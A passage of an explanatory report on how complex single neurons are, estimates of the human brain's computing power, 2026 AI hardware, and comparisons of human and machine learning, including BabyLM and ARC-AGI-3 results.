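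In 2020 Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and colleagues reported a new kind of electrical pulse in the dendrites of human neurons, using tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. Unlike an ordinary spike, which is all or nothing, this calcium-dependent pulse is largest when the input is just strong enough to trigger it, and shrinks as the input grows. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) explain that a dendrite with this pulse responds to input X alone or input Y alone but not to both together, so it computes exclusive-or. The cell body fires if at least one input gets through, and NMDA spikes elsewhere in the cell require several inputs at once.

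Gidon's group recorded the pulse in real tissue but demonstrated exclusive-or only in a computer model, so nobody has yet observed a living brain using it. Three artificial units can compute exclusive-or, so a dendrite that does so refutes the idea that a neuron is equivalent to one unit but doesn't show that it is equivalent to thousands.

### A deep network that imitates one neuron

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tried in 2021 to put a number on the whole cell. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, his doctoral thesis, reprints the study. It had four steps:

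1. The researchers took an existing computer model of a large neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, which has six layers. The model reproduces the cell's shape in three dimensions and calculates the voltage along it from thousands of equations.
2. They sent random spikes to synapses spread evenly over the dendrites, and recorded the neuron's output for more than 200 hours of simulated time.
3. They trained artificial networks to predict, for every millisecond, whether the neuron would spike, given only the recent input.
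4. They varied the depth and width of the networks, and how far back in time each could look, to find the smallest that predicted well.

The researchers scored each network by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it rated a spike as more likely in a randomly chosen millisecond when the neuron spiked than in one when it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They counted 0.991 as good enough.

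The researchers first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, and a network with a single hidden unit scored 0.997, which shows that the method can identify a simple neuron. The layer 5 neuron was much harder to match. Networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer all failed. The first to succeed was a temporal convolutional network, in which each unit takes input from a short stretch of time in the layer below. It had seven layers of 128 units and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Further searches found other networks that passed, with between five and eight layers. In *In the Spotlight*, ELSC, the researchers' own institute, puts the size at roughly 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons, which is about the total in five to seven layers of 128 units.

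Beniaguev's group then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron and raised the input rate so that the neuron fired as often as before. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units and only 43 milliseconds of input history could now match it. Most of the depth the network had needed was therefore due to NMDA receptors and their interaction with the shape of the dendrites. The neuron was still more complicated than an integrate-and-fire neuron, which needs only one hidden unit.

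In a smaller experiment, the group modelled nine synapses on one branch of a mouse neuron. A network with four hidden units could imitate the branch. One of the four units responded most when the synapses fired in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body, so even a single branch can distinguish sequences of the same spikes in different orders.

The trained network ran about 2,000 times faster than the biophysical simulation it imitated. Almost all the detail in the simulation's thousands of equations was unnecessary for predicting when the cell fires. This result suggests that neurons are less complex than the simulation implies, although people usually cite the research as evidence of how complex they are.

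### A much smaller imitation

Beniaguev and his co-authors warned that their network was an upper bound, since a smaller one might do equally well. The bound turned out to be loose, at least when measured in parameters, although they had thought it might be fairly tight.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, designed a model to suit the same simulated recordings, which Beniaguev's group had made public. A convolutional network has to process all of the last 153 milliseconds of input for each prediction. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron instead keeps a running summary in about 20 memory units, each fading at its own rate. At every step, a small network with one hidden layer uses the new input and the current memory to calculate how the memory should change. A variant called Branch-ELM first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, much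 as a branch of a dendrite might.

| Imitating model | Parameters needed for an AUC of about 0.991 |
|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million |
| LSTM | 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 |
| Branch-ELM neuron | 8,000 |

The ELM neuron has about 190 times fewer parameters than the convolutional network, and Branch-ELM has about 1,250 times fewer. The LSTM, a general-purpose network with memory that dates from 1997, is perhaps the most telling case. It needs less than a thirtieth of the convolutional network's parameters, although its inventors did not design it to imitate dendrites. A standard artificial unit that received all 1,278 of the simulated neuron's inputs would have 1,279 parameters, and Branch-ELM has only about six times as many.

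Part of the original conclusion still holds, because the neuron does more than add its inputs. When Spieler and colleagues removed the ELM neuron's hidden layer, its predictions became clearly worse. The model also needed between 10 and 20 memory units to predict accurately. But the figure of five to eight layers measures how hard it is for one type of network to imitate the neuron, and is weak evidence about the neuron itself. The ELM neuron's small number of parameters doesn't make the calculation trivial either, because the model reuses them every millisecond.

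Spieler and colleagues also tested ELM neurons as components for AI, on tasks that require connecting distant pieces of a long sequence. The ELM neurons beat the classic transformer. In the hardest task, a system receives an image as a string of about 16,000 pixels and must judge whether a line joins two points. The ELM neuron was right more than 70% of the time, while many transformer-based models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Richer units can evidently help with some problems, but they don't seem necessary for most of what AI now does, since the leading models use simple ones.

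### Human neurons and rat neurons

If complicated neurons help to explain intelligence, one might expect human neurons to be more complicated than those of less intelligent animals. Human neurons are certainly larger. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, reports that the dendrites of an average human neuron in layers 2 and 3 have a total length of 11.6 millimetres, compared with 5.5 millimetres in rodents.

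In 2018, Guy Eyal and colleagues made an early attempt to turn such differences into a measure of computation in *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*. They proposed counting how many NMDA spikes a neuron can produce at once without the spikes affecting one another. In their models, a human neuron from layers 2 and 3 could produce about 25, and a rat neuron 14. They regarded the count as a lower bound, because branches that interfere with each other when all are active may still work separately when only a few are.

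The most thorough comparison is *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a January 2025 preprint by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, including Beniaguev, Segev and London. PNAS published the final version in July 2026 under a different title. The team built computer models of 12 human and 12 rat neurons, three from each species for each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. They ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each neuron with random input, adjusted so that every neuron fired about once a second.

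In 2021 the researchers had looked for the smallest network that could imitate a neuron. This time they kept the network the same, with three layers of 128 units, and measured how badly it did. A neuron that is harder to imitate gets a higher score on what they call the Functional Complexity Index, or FCI:

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator is always 2 and sets the scale. A nearly perfect AUC of 0.999 gives an FCI of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an FCI of 1.

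The human neurons averaged 0.3803 and the rat neurons 0.2244. The two groups did not overlap. The lowest human score is 0.3146 and the highest rat score is 0.2510 in the team's dataset, *FCI neuron TCNs*, on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face. Human neurons score about 70% higher, but that difference is hard to interpret on this scale. Converted back through the formula, the averages correspond to an AUC of about 0.994 for human neurons and 0.997 for rat neurons. The network does well with both, although it falls short of a perfect AUC of 1 by twice as much with the human neurons. AUC slightly overstates the network's performance, because a neuron that fires once a second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, and a network can have a very high AUC while missing individual spikes.

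Both shape and synapses contributed to the difference. When the team gave all 24 neurons rat synapses, the human neurons still scored higher, but by less. Giving all 24 neurons human synapses raised scores in both species. The human synapses in these models have stronger currents and NMDA receptors that respond more sharply to voltage. Neither property alone raised the scores much. Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge some conflicting evidence about whether real human synapses differ from rat synapses in this way.

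Of the 58 measurements of shape tested, the total surface area of the dendrites predicted the scores best, accounting for 74% of the variation between neurons. The index may therefore partly measure size. The models have one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse for every thousandth of a millimetre of dendrite, so a neuron with twice the length has twice as many inputs, and the same small network has to process all of them. The team also reports that 23 measurements together explain the scores completely. Almost any 23 measurements would do so, because an equation with 23 adjustable weights and a constant can fit 24 points exactly.

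Other research makes human neurons look less exceptional. In *Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Yoon (2024) studied how human cells respond as more of their synapses become active. The point at which the response stopped being a simple sum depended on the synapse's distance from the main trunk of the dendrites. Yoon found similar rules in rodents and suggests that they are common to this type of neuron. A human neuron may therefore be a larger version of a rodent one. Its shape could also matter for reasons largely unrelated to what one cell computes. *Of mice and men*, a 2025 study that reconstructed layers 2 and 3 of the cortex by computer, links the shape of human dendrites to how neurons connect, and finds that human neurons form more complex networks than mouse neurons despite being more thinly spread.

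Publicity for the PNAS paper went well beyond the results. In AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, the Hebrew University compares human neurons with those of "other mammals" and uses telling cats from dogs as an example of what they can compute. Dolan (2026) also refers to other mammals in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*. The team compared human neurons only with rat neurons, and gave them random spikes rather than pictures. Without scores for monkeys, elephants or whales, nobody can tell whether the index rises with intelligence or just with cell size.

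### Whether the brain uses the complexity

All these measurements depend on simulated neurons, which are only as accurate as the biological data behind them. Aizenbud and colleagues lacked the data to include the channels that let human dendrites produce sodium and calcium pulses, including the kind that Gidon's group discovered. Real human neurons could therefore be harder to imitate than the models, or easier if a missing channel makes a cell's behaviour more regular.

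Random input also differs from what neurons receive in a living brain. It is useful for mapping everything a neuron might do, but the signals in a working brain are highly structured and may use only a small part of a neuron's range. Beniaguev's group found that their seven-layer network could handle input that was bunched together in time or confined to part of the dendrites, although its training data included neither, and that deeper networks did better than shallow ones. These patterns were still artificial, not recordings of the input a neuron receives while an animal is behaving.

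Even a perfect measure of how hard a neuron is to imitate would not show that the neuron's complexity is useful. Boiling water is extremely hard to predict, but it doesn't solve problems. Evolution may have made dendrites long so they can reach more cells, and the complicated interactions between synapses could be partly a side effect that the brain tolerates or even suppresses. In its account of the 2021 study, ELSC leaves it to future research to find out which of the neuron's capabilities the brain actually uses.

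Comparing a neuron to a deep network also makes it sound more adaptable than it probably is. Engineers training a deep network can change the weights in every layer. Beniaguev points out that learning in a neuron happens mainly at the synapses, which correspond to the input layer of the network that imitates it. The later layers represent the fixed physics of the cell. Neurons can change in some other ways, such as adjusting how strongly a whole branch responds, but a seven-layer network whose later layers hardly change can learn far less than one that can change in every layer.

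Beniaguev's thesis sketches a more direct test. Because the imitating network is an ordinary artificial network, a programmer can use it to calculate where the neuron's synapses should go, and how strong they should be, to perform a chosen task. The programmer can then try that arrangement in the biophysical model. If one simulated cell learned to recognise handwritten digits this way, that would be much better evidence of useful computing power than any measure of how hard the neuron is to imitate. Beniaguev first attempted exclusive-or but ran into technical difficulties.

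The experiments so far rule out the simplest view of the neuron, but they don't establish that intelligence needs anything more elaborate. They also leave the size of an artificial equivalent uncertain, with figures for the same simulated cell ranging from 8,000 to 10 million parameters. That uncertainty carries over to any estimate of a whole brain's computation that scales up from a single neuron.

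## Estimates of the brain's computing power

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to estimate the whole brain's computing power from facts about neurons. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software. His background is in philosophy, so he consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists. He used four methods: modelling the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from the computing power machines need to do the job of one part of the brain, applying physical limits on energy, and comparing how fast brains and computers move information.

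### Modelling the mechanisms

Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts the signals passing between neurons and asks how much arithmetic a computer needs to imitate each one. Events inside a cell affect a task only if they change the signals the cell sends, so a model can leave out everything else. The basic sum is:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse = FLOP/s

- Low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
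- High end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The average spike rate is lower than many people assume. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average, but the energy that spikes use limits the average rate. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second for each neuron in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 a second would take more than the whole body uses. He estimated that the average in the cortex was 0.16 spikes a second. Recordings from living brains often give higher averages, perhaps because they tend to pick up the most active cells.

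One FLOP per spike is enough if the spike only adds the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage. An artificial unit also has to multiply because its inputs can take any value, whereas a spike is either present or absent. The upper figure of 100 allows for more complicated effects. Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, assigns 40 FLOP to the way a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds.

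A model must also work out when each neuron fires. This might seem a negligible extra, since a brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. But a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, whether or not any spikes arrive, and the cost then depends heavily on how the programmer models a neuron. Carlsmith compares several models, rounding the number of neurons to 10¹¹:

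| Model of the neuron | FLOP for each neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model, which uses two equations | 13 every millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the cell's ion channels but not its shape | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network trained to imitate a cortical neuron | 2 × 10⁷ every millisecond | 2 × 10²¹ |
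| The detailed simulation that the network imitates | perhaps 10¹⁰ every millisecond | perhaps 10²⁴ |

He thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model already includes more than the brain's tasks require, so his range for firing decisions is also 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

The deep network in the table, a seven-layer one from Beniaguev's group, does about ten million multiplications and ten million additions for each millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Using one such network for every neuron gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Carlsmith treated this as weak evidence, partly because a smaller network might do the same job.

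Branch-ELM later imitated a rat cortical neuron with about 8,000 parameters. If each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, the total for 10¹¹ neurons falls to about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This total still counts every neuron as a large cortical cell, but only about 16 billion human neurons are in the cortex, and most of the others are tiny cells in the cerebellum. The cortical neurons alone would need roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, three times the top of the range. This could be too low because human neurons are somewhat harder to imitate than rat neurons, but most of the original, much larger figure came from the choice of network.

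Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a more general reason why dendrites might not add much computation. They branch like a tree, so the points where a neuron can combine signals in a complicated way can't outnumber its inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a rule that takes 10 FLOP. The total is 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each apply such a rule to 100 inputs before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120. Even one rule for every input would multiply the total by only about 11.

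Carlsmith points out a gap in this argument. The basic estimate above counts computation only for synapses that receive a spike, and very few do in any given millisecond. If a model has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, whether or not spikes arrive, dendrites could raise the total by a factor of 100 or 1,000. Some experts doubt that such frequent updates are necessary, since a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then compute its spikes together.

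The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how the brain learns. Simple versions of Hebb's rule take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP for each change to a synapse. A method like the one engineers use to train artificial networks would roughly double the computation needed to run the brain model. A more elaborate theory, in which each synapse has several interacting parts that change at different speeds, might multiply it by 2 to 30. None of these would take the total far outside the range, but a method that needs much more computation could.

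Carlsmith accepts that glia, neuromodulators and the chemistry inside cells may in some cases be important for thinking. He argues that they add little to the computation because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes, or have a less obvious role in the brain's tasks. For instance, an adult brain grows at most hundreds of new neurons a day, compared with at least 10¹³ spikes at synapses every second, so even a very large calculation for each new neuron would hardly affect the total. A process can therefore be biologically complicated, and even essential, without adding much to the computing power needed to match the brain.

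Much larger figures generally come from requiring more detail. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for brain emulation at different levels of detail. Their figures run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of the average activity of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, attendees put the necessary level between a network of spiking neurons, at 10¹⁸, and a model of the cell's chemical reactions, at 10²⁵. People who doubted that emulation was possible were probably unlikely to attend. Emulation is also a stricter goal than Carlsmith's, since his computer can use any method to do what brains do.

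Experts disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Some start with simple models that have had some success, and these experts want a reason before adding anything. Others start with everything biologists have found in a neuron and want proof before they leave anything out. Current experiments are too limited to satisfy either side, so an expert's estimate depends a good deal on where the expert starts.

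### Scaling up from a part of the brain

Researchers can also estimate the brain's computing power without modelling neurons. They choose a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, measure the computation the machine uses, and scale it up to the size of the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye that begins processing images. He took its job to be detecting edges and motion, which a computer could do with about 10⁹ calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

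The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It adapts to different levels of light, anticipates where a moving object is going, and signals when something predictable fails to appear. Recent deep networks predict the retina's output better than earlier models did, and Carlsmith estimates that they would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina. That is at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, although the networks don't reproduce everything the retina does.

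The scaling factor is uncertain too. The brain is between a thousand and a million times the size of the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's figure by this range gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, and scaling up the deep-network figures gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. The higher range could be misleading, as could the estimate that uses a deep network for each neuron, because a network that predicts a cell's output may do far more arithmetic than the cell's function requires.

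Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for the visual cortex, the part of the cortex that processes what the eyes send. It has four steps:

1. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. At ten images a second, about as fast as people can recognise them, it needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
2. The network is not fully as good as a person, so he multiplies by 100, which gives 10¹² FLOP/s.
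3. He supposes that recognising images takes up about 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, and that the visual cortex has 1–10% of the brain's neurons. The task then uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain.
4. Dividing by that share gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Other plausible guesses give answers as low as 10¹³ or as high as 3 × 10¹⁷. He calls his inputs "very made-up", and the visual cortex does many things besides naming objects. The calculation only weakly supports the range from the first method, but it relies on mostly different assumptions.

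### The limit set by energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much computing of a certain kind anything can do with that. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least a minimum amount of heat, equal to kT ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature, about 310 kelvin in a human body. The minimum is therefore about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so:

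20 watts ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits erased per second

Turning this into FLOP/s requires assuming how many bits each FLOP erases. At one bit per FLOP, the limit is 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If each FLOP erases an 8-bit number, the limit is about 10²¹. The circuits that multiply numbers in today's chips erase many more bits in intermediate steps, so a computer that used them would be limited to about 10¹⁹, even if it wasted no other energy.

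These are limits for a computer running on 20 watts. They also limit the computing power needed to match a brain only if the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP, or every few FLOP, that a computer needs to replace it. Physics doesn't guarantee this, because a machine can in theory do very long calculations while erasing almost nothing, by keeping enough information to run each step backwards.

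Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were nonetheless quite confident that the brain's requirements are far below the limit, mainly because real cells are nowhere near this efficient. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the physical minimum energy for the information they handle. Dividing 7 × 10²¹ by those factors gives roughly 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ bits a second. These figures are about as large as one would expect if the first method were right, although they measure bits rather than FLOP and so aren't another estimate of the same quantity.

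Energy use also provides a rough check on how much computation learning requires. Lennie attributed 28% of the energy used by the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, to keeping neurons ready to fire, 13% to spikes, and 13% to restoring the neurons' chemical balance afterwards. That leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If computation is roughly proportional to energy use, including learning should at most double the estimate of total computation.

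### Communication inside the brain

Computers often spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic, and brains may have a similar problem. If the brain can move only a certain amount of information each second, extra computing capacity would go unused, so we can learn something about how much it computes from how much it communicates.

AI Impacts estimated the brain's computing power using traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a computer can follow links through a large network of data. It counted each spike at a synapse as one link followed, which gave the brain 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, its computing power would be 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

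Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, compared the brain with a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and judged that the chip moves information at least as well. By the same reasoning, the brain needs no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is at most a hundredth of AI Impacts' figure, largely because the two comparisons use different machines and different measures of communication. Carlsmith did not check either calculation, and neither deserves much weight.

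### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do tasks as well as a human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts he spoke to may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole.

He also stresses that an amount of computing power can be enough without being necessary. He compares the problem to planning a bridge with only one other bridge to study. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. For example, about 30 neurons in the stomach of a crab or lobster produce a rhythm that controls its muscles, and modellers can reproduce it well with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons. A programmer who only wanted the rhythm could probably write it directly, without simulating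 any neurons. Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, points out that the biological details help it to move smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models cannot do, so the shortcut may lose that ability. Even so, the computation needed to simulate a circuit is a poor guide to the least its function requires.

All the estimates assume that the computer has plenty of memory and can move data quickly, and that the software already exists. Carlsmith says creating the software could be very hard, and that his figures don't mean machines as capable as people will arrive soon.

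### Dettmers's estimate and Byrnes's reply

Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, gave a much higher estimate of 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in a 2015 blog post. He argued that a single neuron is comparable to a whole convolutional network, a type of artificial neural network widely used for images. He considered his estimate a lower bound because it left out glia, gene regulation, most of the chemistry inside cells and the computation needed for learning. He concluded from this estimate and the limits of computer hardware that a "technological singularity", or runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century.

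Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2021 in *comments on the singularity is nowhere near*. He lays out the calculation as a product:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 10²¹

This estimate assumes 86 billion neurons, each updated 200 times a second. Each neuron has 10,000 synapses and 50 dendrites with five branches each, and the states of the synapses and branches both matter for five time steps. Byrnes mostly accepts the individual numbers but objects to multiplying them all together. The product allows at least one FLOP for every combination of a synapse, a branch and a recent time step for each. But most synapses are far from any given branch and influence it only through the combined activity of their own part of the cell. A program could calculate the synapses first and then the branches, so the two amounts of computation should be added. The program doesn't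 need to revisit the last five steps, because it can keep a running record of the cell's state, much as Branch-ELM does. Most synapses are also silent in any given step.

Together these changes lower the total by a factor of about 50,000, to around 2 × 10¹⁶, which is within Carlsmith's range. The corrected calculation still uses most of Dettmers's inputs. Byrnes asks readers not to treat the result as his own estimate, because he was arguing only against the original figure. In December 2025 he added that he was more confident than ever in the argument.

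The larger problem is that Dettmers's estimate counts the operations used by only one method, the brain's. To show that machines cannot match the brain, he would need to know the least computation that any method could use. He anticipates this objection and calls it arrogant to expect better algorithms than the brain's when nobody understands how it learns. That is a fair warning against assuming that a more efficient method exists, but it doesn't show that none does.

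### Chips and data centres in 2026

When Carlsmith wrote, a V100 chip did about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. The Fugaku supercomputer did about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and cost about $1 billion. Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip, does about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and draws about a kilowatt. The largest AI data centres of 2026 draw about a gigawatt. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a gigawatt can run 500,000 of them, for a total of about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

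| If matching a brain takes | B200 chips for one brain | Brains that a one-gigawatt data centre could match |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1/200 | 100 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1/2 | 1 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 50 | 10,000 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 500,000 | 1 |

The table counts only arithmetic and assumes the chips run at full speed, which real programs rarely reach. Memory is a tighter constraint. A B200 holds a little under 200 gigabytes, so storing the 60 to 600 terabytes that the brain's synapses might hold would take roughly 300 to 3,000 chips, even if half a chip could do the calculations. In one brain simulation, Eugene Izhikevich, whose neuron model appears in the earlier table, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every time step.

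The brain is still far more energy-efficient. If it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, a B200 needs about 500 watts, or 25 times as much power, for the same work. This makes machines more expensive to run but hardly rules them out, since 500 watts costs about five cents an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range, in 2008, and single AI chips did so in the early 2020s. No system yet does every cognitive task as well as people do. This may be because 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too low, or because it is enough but nobody has found the right software. The lack of such a system doesn't show which explanation is right, because a powerful enough computer with the wrong software would fail just as an underpowered one would.

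If the brain's computing power is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, forecasts that expected human-level AI as soon as computers matched it were too early. But that estimate also weakens one version of the argument from complexity, which holds that the brain does too much computing for machines to match. For that to be a serious obstacle now, the true requirement would have to be near or above 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith considers unlikely. The brain's complexity could still delay the discovery of the software, which for current AI mostly means training.

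## Comparisons of how people and machines learn and perform

Training a language model takes far more words than any child hears. People also keep learning throughout their lives, and can usually cope with a game or a job that nobody prepared them for. Critics of current AI treat these differences as the best evidence that the brain learns in a way engineers have not yet found.

### Words heard and words read

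Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, roughly the most a child is likely to hear by early adolescence. They estimate that language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words and still do worse than people on many tests.

For some recent models the ratio is larger still. Many leading developers no longer publish the size of their training data, but Alibaba said that it trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens. A token is the fragment of text that a model handles at one time, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so:

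36 × 10¹² × 0.75 ÷ 10⁸ = 270,000

Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 600,000 years to finish the model's training text. The comparison is a little unfair, since that text includes computer code and more than a hundred languages, and the model learns far more facts than a child does.

Children learn from more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who doubts that language models can reach human level, estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through sight, assuming 16,000 waking hours and two million bytes a second through the optic nerves. Qwen3's training text comes to about the same amount, at four bytes per token. LeCun concludes that machines need to learn from more than text. But blind children also learn to talk and reason, so most of the visual data can't be essential, and how children learn from so few words still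 needs explaining.

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage covered about 1% of his waking hours. The network learned only which speech tended to go with which pictures. Given a word and four pictures from the footage, it chose the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A general-purpose method can therefore learn some nouns from a child's data without any built-in knowledge of language. The experiment did not test grammar or reasoning.

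The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests the grammar of language models trained on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a stricter track. The fourth contest keeps both limits and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026), the organisers hope to make training cheaper and to produce models similar enough to children that experiments on the models reveal something about people.

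In the first contest, the winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words. They used a design called LTG-BERT, which is trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks is also trained to predict hidden words, but the choice of hidden words changes during training. A typical test checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks".

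Much of grammar can evidently be learned without trillions of words or a brain. Entrants to the BabyLM contest do have an advantage over children, because they may go through the data ten times and use as much computation as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones is also a small part of what a twelve-year-old can do, and no BabyLM entry comes near a child's general ability. Most of the extra text used to train a large model probably contributes to its knowledge and reasoning.

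### Unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents 135 small video games built to test how well a system copes with something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and depend only on ideas the foundation thinks everyone has, such as that objects persist and can block each other. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

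The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level:

score = (actions a person needs ÷ actions the AI needs)²

An AI that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking between actions does not lower the score. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero.

The foundation claims that people can solve every game, but a typical person would probably not solve all 135. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level.

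Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the release in March 2026, 0.5%. The record then rose to 1.5% with Opus 4.8 and 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol (Alberto, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (EconoTimes, 2026) still reported that figure in late October.

The 99.9% score comes from a different harness (the software that connects a model to the games). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses older material when the record gets long. Memory seems to have mattered more than extra reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored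 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the Standard harness.

The Standard score is the better one for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for the test. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the games. One such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

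In the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. However, the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried.

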